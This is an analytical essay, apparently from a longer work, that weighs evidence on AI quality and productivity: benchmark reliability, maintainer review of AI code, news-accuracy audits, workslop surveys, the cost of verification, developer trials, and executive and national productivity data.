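The critics' argument depends on AI working badly, and many systems in use before ChatGPT did. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that many AI products did not work and that even critics tended to overlook this. People debated whether an algorithm was fair or explainable, but assumed that it worked.

Raji and colleagues started from a public database of more than 800 controversies over AI and other algorithms. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four classes. A more capable model would prevent some of these failures but not others:

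| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data cannot reveal the answer, as when software tries to identify criminals by their faces | No |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features | Sometimes, but developers can still leave out a safeguard |
| Failures after deployment | The system meets unfamiliar conditions, attackers or unexpected uses | Partly |
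| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the product can do | Only if the product catches up with the claims |

Robodebt attempted an impossible task, since nobody can work out fortnightly income from an annual total. Evolv's advertising was a communication failure.

The 283 cases can't show how often AI fails, because a database of controversies leaves out systems that worked without incident. But Raji and colleagues also mention that New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100 percent, a failure it could hardly have missed.

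Part of the paper has dated, because language models can now do much more than when it was written. Raji and colleagues called worries about humans losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature", and thought that people who feared language models tended to dismiss the models' practical limits.

### A proof that nobody can read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

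The proof is about 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take 197 days. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

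Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If quality means how well work meets the need it was made for, the project's output was excellent for people who needed to know whether the hypothesis is true but hopeless for those who wanted to understand why. Mathematicians disagree about which need matters more.

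The November 2026 proof shows that AI can do difficult intellectual work. But it is weak evidence of how well AI does office work, because no program can check a market analysis or a letter to a patient line by line. For most work, a person has to find the mistakes, and the effort this takes depends on how often the AI makes them and how predictable they are.

### Right once and right every time

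*Humanity's First Exam* measures how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers at Google wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, and put every question to 18 models six times. They calculated an ordinary score, which is the chance of a correct answer on one try, and a much stricter score, which is the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

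The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on one try, but averaged 86 percent on the stricter test, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97 percent chance of getting each question right would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

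A user can learn to avoid a question that the AI always gets wrong, but the failures were hard to predict from similar questions. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on any of four versions of a question, it usually did so on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. A manager who tried three typical cases before handing a task to the AI could easily miss the one it gets wrong.

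Models score lower on the exam than they would on randomly selected easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On questions without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict test, and much office work involves only text.

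Four people each answered the original version of every question, without a calculator or web search, and were right 90.8 percent of the time. So the best models beat a typical person on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people could get 16 in a row, but people's small mistakes would presumably add up too.

How much consistency matters depends on how the answer is used. The one-try score is a fair guide for a first draft that someone will rewrite, but the strict score is much closer to what an agency needs to know when its system answers thousands of benefit claimants without human review.

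### Code that a maintainer would accept

Automated tests can show that code does what it should, but a software project's maintainers also care whether a change is easy to read, stays within the task and leaves the rest of the program intact. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their projects. It found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

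METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR reports AI's results as a share of that rate. If they accepted 34 percent of an AI's changes, the AI would score 50 percent.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, was built to apply the maintainers' standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced developers wrote the first version's tasks, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the next version graded each change with hidden tests and a maintainer's criteria, which included the project's conventions and style.

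Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is far too low for a company that wants to accept AI's code without reading it. But Cognition chose hard tasks, and a change that a maintainer rejects may need only a few minutes' work to fix. A tool that scores this well on hard tasks could save a lot of time for a programmer who reads the code anyway.

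### What AI gets wrong about the news

Few people will check a chatbot's answer about the news the way a maintainer checks code. One of the largest audits of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

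The 45 percent figure includes problems other than false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included links that did not support the claim and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. Google's Gemini raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for each of the others.

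The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or required judgement. Not counting sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have some interest in the outcome. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The audit did not compare the answers with what people would have learned from a search engine or a newspaper. Still, an error rate of one in five is serious for answers that people read as fact. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

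The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own results, 37 percent of answers had significant problems, down from 51 percent in its earlier study, published in February 2025. Suppliers have replaced the models several times since, so the latest big audit describes assistants that are more than a year out of date. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, a tenth of people in a large survey were using chatbots for news.

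Two smaller tests from August 2026 had mixed results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online, several repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published corrections. Both tests used questions designed around falsehoods, so neither measures how often AI gets ordinary news questions wrong.

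### Interviews that went better than recruiters expected

Experts can also underestimate AI. In a field experiment on voice interviews, first published in 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI or a choice between the two. Professional recruiters had forecast beforehand that the AI would do worse than human interviewers.

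In the study, job offers rose by 12 percent, from 8.7 to 9.7 percent of applicants, or about one more offer for every hundred applicants. The number who started work rose by 18 percent, and the number still employed after a month by 17 percent. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI.

This is better evidence of quality than a panel's opinion of the interviews, because it includes what happened to the people hired. The task also suited AI, because interviews for entry-level jobs cover much the same topics every time. Human recruiters still read or listened to the results and decided whom to hire. They would have had to assess a colleague's interview too, so checking the AI's interviews added little work.

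### What the workslop surveys measure

When someone passes on AI's work without checking it, a colleague may have to check it instead. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab published the first survey of workslop, which they define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance the task (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online.

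BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 percent of the workers surveyed had received workslop in the previous month, and 53 percent admitted sending it at least sometimes. Each incident took the recipient almost two hours to sort out. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, which comes to about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people (10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12).

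Respondents also estimated that 15.4 percent of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the monthly cost of $186, which would cover about two incidents if an hour of a desk worker's time is worth $48. Two incidents would make up 15.4 percent of someone's incoming work only if they received about 13 pieces of work a month. Respondents may have counted only substantial documents, or they may have been guessing.

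They also had to guess whether AI had written what they received. The figures aren't compared with any for work that people did without AI, although colleagues were sending each other padded memos long before 2022. BetterUp sells coaching to companies worried about how their staff work together, so it benefits if workslop looks expensive.

*Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026), an account of two articles about AI degrading what companies know, also gives a figure of $9 million a year. This appears to be BetterUp's earlier estimate.

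Later surveys used different questions, so they don't show whether workslop is increasing. In November 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported on an international study in which about 66 percent of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. That figure isn't directly comparable with BetterUp's 40 percent, because BetterUp asked only Americans, and only about a single month. In a survey of technology workers by the conference company Web Summit, 59 percent said AI had increased their workload (Constantin, 2026, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*). They might have been correcting more mistakes or taking on more projects.

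The polling company Gallup also found benefits. Frequent users of AI said they spent less time searching and writing, though most noticed no change in the mental effort their work required (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). These results can all be true. If AI writes a report faster but someone then has to check it, the writer may save time while the total work stays the same or grows.

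### When checking takes longer than doing the work

The verification burden is the time and effort a person spends checking AI output for which they remain responsible. Ignoring mistakes that the check misses, AI saves time if

prompting + checking + (chance of repair × repair time) < time to do the task without AI

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes 5 minutes to write the prompt and 20 to check the result, and there is a 30 percent chance that the result needs a 40-minute repair. The expected total is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 37 minutes, a saving of 23. If the check takes 45 minutes instead, the expected total is 62 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. AI saves time in this example only if checking takes less than 43 minutes.

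The output is equally good in both cases, so accuracy alone does not determine whether AI is worth using. For the task with the 45-minute check, halving the error rate would save 6 minutes, while halving the checking time would save more than 22. A company might therefore gain more from making work easier to check than from a somewhat better model. For example, it could have the AI link each figure to its source page. A more reliable model can also reduce checking, but only if people know they can trust it.

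Checking is often harder to plan than the work itself. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineering researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out that people usually know when they have finished making something. Someone checking AI's work doesn't know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like, so knowing when to stop is harder. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports Feigh's argument and concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth. That may be true for tasks like the one with the 45-minute check, but Feigh's argument does not show that most tasks are like that.

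People who check AI output for the mistakes a human colleague would make may also look in the wrong places. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. A reviewer who concentrates on the difficult reasoning, as they might with a new employee's report, could miss a number that the AI misread from a chart.

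### Why people skip the check

The person using AI can also save time by sending the output to a colleague unchecked. Suppose a faulty output takes the colleague 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with, as BetterUp's respondents reported. With a 30 percent chance of a fault, the colleague loses about 35 minutes on average. The table compares the options for the same one-hour task.

| | Sender's time | Colleague's expected time | Total |
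|---|---|---|---|
| Sender works without AI | 60 min | 0 | 60 min |
| AI, with a 20-minute check | 37 min | 0 | 37 min |
| AI, with a 45-minute check | 62 min | 0 | 62 min |
| AI, with no check | 5 min | 35 min | 40 min |

With the 20-minute check, the sender and recipient together save 3 minutes compared with not checking, but the sender loses 32. A sender who cares only about their own time will therefore skip it. The same problem arises when a company's chatbot wastes its customers' time, except that the recipient here is a colleague, who may complain.

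*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes research in which 66 percent of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The question was whether they had ever done so, and some uses, such as suggesting a title for a meeting, need little checking. But some of the unchecked work matters. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised because an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government contained several errors made by AI.

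A usage mandate can make this worse if it counts how often staff use AI and ignores the time they spend on checking.

### The cost of the errors that get through

Even a careful check misses some mistakes, and people make mistakes without AI too. Let m be the chance that a mistake survives in the AI-assisted work, h the same chance when a person works alone, and L the cost of a surviving mistake, measured in minutes. AI is then worth using if

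prompting + checking + expected repair + m × L < time to do the task without AI + h × L

In the example with the 20-minute check, AI saves 23 minutes. Suppose mistakes survive in 3 percent of the AI-assisted work and 1 percent of the person's own. AI is worth using only if a surviving mistake does less harm than losing 23 / 0.02 = 1,150 minutes, or about 19 hours. A mistake in the notes from a routine meeting will rarely do that much harm, but one in a contract or a prescription easily could. If AI-assisted work contains fewer surviving mistakes than the person's own, the case for using AI gets stronger as mistakes become more harmful.

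Checking becomes harder to justify as models improve. When 30 percent of the output is faulty, a person who spends 20 minutes checking each piece finds a fault about every hour. When only 1 percent is faulty, they spend about 33 hours checking for each fault they find. Skipping the check is then reasonable unless missing a fault would be worse than losing 33 hours of work. But someone who has found nothing wrong for weeks may also stop checking carefully when a mistake would be that serious.

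The user also has to be able to recognise a mistake. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes a user who can't judge an AI-drafted contract because they don't know what a good one looks like, and who may not realise that something has gone wrong even after it has. An experienced lawyer could check the draft quickly, so AI may save the most time for people who could have done the work themselves. This agrees with Doctorow's point about skilled workers who choose when to use AI.

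Companies may find it hard to keep expert reviewers. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that if these reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more readily and approve its work faster. They also ask where the next generation of experts would come from. They recommend that organisations budget for review as part of the job, because naming a human reviewer achieves little if that person has no time to review.

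### Judging the work or the person who used AI

People's opinions of AI-assisted work are a poor substitute for checking it. In experiments that Meyers and colleagues published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, supervisors had far less trust in employees who used AI than in other employees. The supervisors did not judge the employees' reports, so the difference measures how using AI affects an employee's reputation, and it would have been the same if the AI-assisted reports had been better.

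The supervisors may have been reasonable. If many employees pass on AI's work unread, a supervisor who can't inspect a report has some grounds for caution. But how cautious supervisors are should depend on how good such reports usually are, and they may misjudge this because they go by the AI-written work they have noticed.

About half of the people who had received workslop thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, according to BetterUp. Unlike the supervisors, these people had seen the work. But they noticed the use of AI because the work was bad, and a good report that AI helped to write can pass as entirely human. Fortune (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe, 32.5 percent admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier.

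Suppose AI helps to write 100 reports, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Readers notice that AI was used in half of the bad ones but only a tenth of the good ones. They then know of 18 AI-assisted reports, 10 of which are bad. From these, they would conclude that more than half of AI-assisted reports are bad, when the true share is one in five.

Readers can also overrate AI output, because fluent writing can hide an error that a clumsy draft would have exposed. A manager who wants to know whether AI is helping could mix reports written with and without AI, remove the names, and have someone who knows the subject check the facts and rate each one.

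## Whether firms and economies gain from using AI

Even when AI does a task well, the company using it can gain much less than the time saved on that task suggests. Suppose a programmer spends 40 percent of the week writing code, and AI makes that part three times as fast. A week's work now takes 73 percent as long as before (0.6 + 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.73), so the programmer can do about 36 percent more. The company benefits only if the programmer uses the spare time well and colleagues can keep up. If the company only wins customers from a rival as a result, the economy as a whole gains very little.

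The gain from AI can also be larger than the rise in company profits. If every company in an industry saves $5 on a product and competition forces them all to cut the price by $5, their profit per sale stays the same and their customers get the whole saving. AI can therefore make a company's staff faster without raising its profits, so low profits don't prove that AI is useless.

### Trials with experienced programmers

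METR (2026) follows up a trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent.

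The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. But it is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' work, because its participants used models from early 2025.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers were 18 percent faster and the new ones 4 percent faster. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown.

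METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people.

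Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5 percent, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of almost half. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 5 percent.

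Programmers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to check the programmers' predictions. AI made programmers about 6 percent faster overall and 12 percent faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial time saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that including the missing tasks would have raised the estimate.

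These programmers could choose their tools, and many would not give up AI even for pay. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Their refusals also fit the idea that people keep what works for them, though they may have valued the reduced effort more than the speed.

Trials in other jobs have found clearer gains, including Jabarian and Henkel's trial on job interviews. METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. The models have improved a great deal since then, but METR's trials can't show how much time the models save now.

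### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

One reason for the difference is that people take on different tasks when AI makes them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer by hand, but it isn't very important to the project, so the researcher might sensibly have skipped it without AI. Similarly, if the programmer in the example above would never have done the two 20-hour tasks by hand, AI produced two extra pieces of work for four hours' effort rather than saving 36 hours.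 The value of that work could be large or small.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents said on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

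The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, since it had to estimate the salaries and nobody had to pay. An employee also has little reason to pay for benefits that go to the employer.

METR (2026) analyzed records of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. Claude Code seemed to make them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. METR considers this a rough upper limit on their overall gain, partly because it covers only tasks they had chosen to do with AI.

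### What executives report

The often repeated claim that about 90 percent of executives see no productivity gain from AI comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Executives rated AI's effect on "the volume of sales per employee in your business" over the previous three years by choosing one of five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, and 89 percent chose no effect.

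This is better evidence than most business surveys provide. Central banks run three of the four panels. In the American and British panels, staff check by telephone that respondents are executives, and respondents are not paid to answer. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

However, 31 percent of the firms were not using AI. If all of those firms reported no effect, about 16 percent of the firms that used AI reported an effect (11 / 69). Many of the other users may have used it very little, because a firm counted as a user if it used any one of several technologies, including text generators and robots. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

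Sales per employee is also a narrow measure. If AI helps a company's staff answer questions faster, but the company sells the same amount with the same number of people, its chief executive should report no effect, whether the staff used the saved time to improve service or wasted it.

Yotzov and colleagues averaged the answers by counting a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent in three years. The executives expected much larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4 percent across the four countries and about 2.3 percent in the United States, but 60 percent expected no effect at their own firm.

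Their forecasts deserve some weight because executives in these panels have been fairly good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But they have had little practice at predicting what a new technology will do over three years.

An earlier summary by Yotzov and colleagues gave the share of firms reporting no effect as "over 80%", so articles with different figures may describe the same survey. Fortune put the later figure, 90 percent, in a headline about AI failing to boost productivity. Readers could easily conclude that this share of executives had tried AI and been disappointed.

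Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives attributed a productivity gain of 1.8 percent in 2025 to investment in AI, and expected a gain of 3 percent in 2026 (*AI Survey Appendix*). The 2025 gain alone is about six times what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years.

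A difference in sponsors can't explain the gap, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helps run both this survey and the American part of the other, and its economist Brent Meyer worked on both papers. The wording of the questions may explain some of it. Asking about the gains from AI investment leads firms to think of projects that had a budget, while asking about total sales per employee makes "no effect" an easy answer. A few enthusiastic firms can also raise an average. Firms in the second survey planned to invest an average of $8.3 million in AI in 2026, but the median firm planned only $35,000.

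### Gartner's 3 percent

Gartner's October 2026 release on Targeted News Service was headlined "Just 3% of Organizations Exceed Cost Savings Goals Via Productivity". Reporters soon changed the meaning. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, replaced "exceed" with "hit". TechSpot's headline, *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), suggests that the other 97 percent saved nothing.

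A company that hoped to save $10 million with AI and saved exactly that would have met its goal but not exceeded it. One that saved $8 million would have missed the same goal but still gained a lot of money. These companies would count differently under the three headlines.

Gartner added to the confusion. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports its claim that 97 percent of organisations cannot achieve their desired savings "through productivity alone". By that wording, the company that saved exactly $10 million is among the 3 percent that succeeded. Gartner gave sample sizes for two other findings in the announcement but apparently not for this one.

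Gartner presented the figure at its own conference for human-resources managers, along with three recommendations for them. It sells advice to companies struggling with technology, so it gains when they think they need help. But it also gains when they believe AI will eventually pay off, and its announcement encouraged both beliefs.

A month earlier, another Gartner survey had seemed more encouraging. In the most successful group, 40 percent of respondents reported positive returns from AI. TechInformed points out that Gartner's public release did not define how large a return had to be to count as positive.

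### McKinsey's 37 percent and MIT's 95 percent

In *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, Loran (2026) contrasts that figure with the 37 percent of organisations that see any effect on operating profit. Both figures are percentages of respondents to a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, who were not a random sample of employees. Several respondents may work for one large company, so 37 percent of respondents is not the same as 37 percent of companies. Respondents can also know that AI saves time without knowing how it affects their employer's profit.

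Loran infers that nearly two-thirds of organisations have "banked" none of the value that their employees feel. But a company may have used the time saved to improve its service or lower its prices, and a small saving is hard to see in a large company's profits. Loran and McKinsey both advise companies on how to change, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap between 80 and 37 percent.

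The most pessimistic well-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA project at MIT. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, 95 percent of AI implementations don't increase profits. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They reported that 60 percent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into use successfully.

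The 95 percent includes organisations that never tried such a tool. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 / 20). In the same report, 40 percent of organisations succeeded with general-purpose chatbots, a figure most headlines left out. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and they did not check company accounts. Critics also objected that the sample was small and not random, and that projects had little time to show results. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommended more adaptable agents as the remedy.

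TechSpot also cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC, published in January 2026, in which 56 percent of 4,454 chief executives said AI had neither lowered their costs nor raised their revenue. The table compares the share of respondents in each survey who reported success by that survey's standard.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms, including non-users | Any effect on sales per employee in three years, good or bad | 11% |
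| PwC | 4,454 chief executives | Lower costs or higher revenue | 44% |
| McKinsey | People reporting on their own organisations | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Gartner | Not stated | Savings above the goal, through productivity | 3% |
| MIT | Organisations, including some that never tried a custom tool | A custom tool with a marked and lasting effect | 5% |

These answers are compatible, since a company that saved a little money on customer service in 2025 could count as a success in the PwC and McKinsey surveys but as a failure in the other three. Quoting only the 3 percent or the 44 percent can make AI look like a disaster or a fair success.

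### Where the gain gets stuck

In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that at almost every company, staff report gains from AI that managers cannot see in the results of a team or the whole business. He adds that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

A bottleneck like this can prevent a company from benefiting from most of a gain in output. Suppose a team writes 10 software changes a week and its reviewers have time to check 12. With AI the programmers write 20, but the reviewers can still check only 12, so the company releases 12. The programmers truthfully report that their output has doubled, but the company releases only 20 percent more changes, and its backlog of unchecked code grows each week.

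Staff may also be unable to use the time they save. Gibson reports that in a Gartner survey of 1,865 employees, only 21 percent of the time AI freed went into more innovative work. Employees may have spent the rest doing more of their ordinary work or doing it more carefully, but the finding helps to explain why saved hours don't turn into new products.

The way a company pays its managers can discourage it from acting on good advice from a machine. Loran describes how, more than a decade ago, the drinks company Diageo combined data on sales, weather and advertising. The analysis supported, for example, spending more on Guinness advertisements when Ireland's rugby team won. But moving money from one country to another changed which managers would reach their targets and get a bonus. Because the company had not changed the bonuses, the model could have little effect even if it was right.

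Fear of losses slows adoption too. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that businesses are stopping projects that use AI agents when they might be liable for the agents' mistakes. Banks, for example, worry that an agent might buy something a customer doesn't want. One would expect this if people are careless with AI mainly when others bear the losses.

Peck also cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than seven technology giants. Slok concludes that AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The data don't justify "zero", because margins might have fallen without AI and most of these companies had not yet built it deeply into their work. But the data do rule out a large, widespread increase in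 margins.

### Companies that build AI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt. Companies that make AI, such as DeepMind, should find it easier to use than firms in other industries do, because they have early access to the best models and their staff write a lot of code, which AI does well.

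The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. Both statements could be true, though Kavukcuoglu may have been more optimistic in an interview than the company was in its report. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, progress would slow unless researchers became more productive, and AI's help could be what keeps progress steady. Testing this would require knowing how fast Google DeepMind would have progressed without AI, which a steady trend can't show.

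Programmers at OpenAI seem to be producing more. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. In a small but growing share of cases, the changes one person made in a single day would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work.

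Nobody could write that much by hand in a day, although some of the work may have begun earlier. The estimates still measure effort rather than value. Like the researcher's dashboard, a change that would have taken 30 hours might be one that nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

### Danish wages and American productivity

Government records avoid some problems of surveys because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. By the end of 2024, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and the data ruled out average effects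 of more than about 1 percent.

The workers did report saving time, but only about 3 percent of their hours on average, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. An employer who gets an extra hour's work has no obligation to pay more for it, so the tool could be useful even though wages did not change. Wages may also have stayed the same because workers spent the saved time on longer breaks.

The Danish averages could hide effects on particular groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, which estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to it. This would be evidence that employers needed fewer beginners, or expected to need fewer, but not that the work had improved.

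AI's effect is even harder to find in national productivity figures, because they cover everyone, whether or not they use AI. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That increase was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

The bureau calculates productivity by dividing what businesses produce by the hours people work, but it can't compare the result with an American economy without AI. Mark Ma, writing in Fortune, cites evidence that remote work and staff cuts at technology companies explain the rise in productivity since 2021 better than AI does. Spending on AI also makes the figures harder to interpret, because building a data centre adds to national output whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it.

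The likely effect so far is also small compared with overall productivity growth. If the executives' average of 0.29 percent over three years is right, AI has been adding about a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth that varies by much more than that for other reasons. Even the 2.3 percent that American executives expect over the next three years would add only about three-quarters of a point a year.

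Economists' forecasts differ widely. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that it could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, or about 16 percent in all. Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu's measure of productivity excludes gains that come from giving workers more equipment. He also relied on early estimates of how much time AI saves on a task and how many tasks it can do profitably, and both have probably risen since. An annual figure of 2.1 percent can't show which forecast is right, especially as Briggs and Kodnani expected the gains to come only after many companies had adopted AI.

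### Missing value or late value

One would expect executives to report no effect, and profit margins and wages to stay flat, whether AI has little value for most firms or its value is real but delayed, as in the productivity J-curve. Critics and their opponents both cite these findings, but neither side can use them to settle the dispute.

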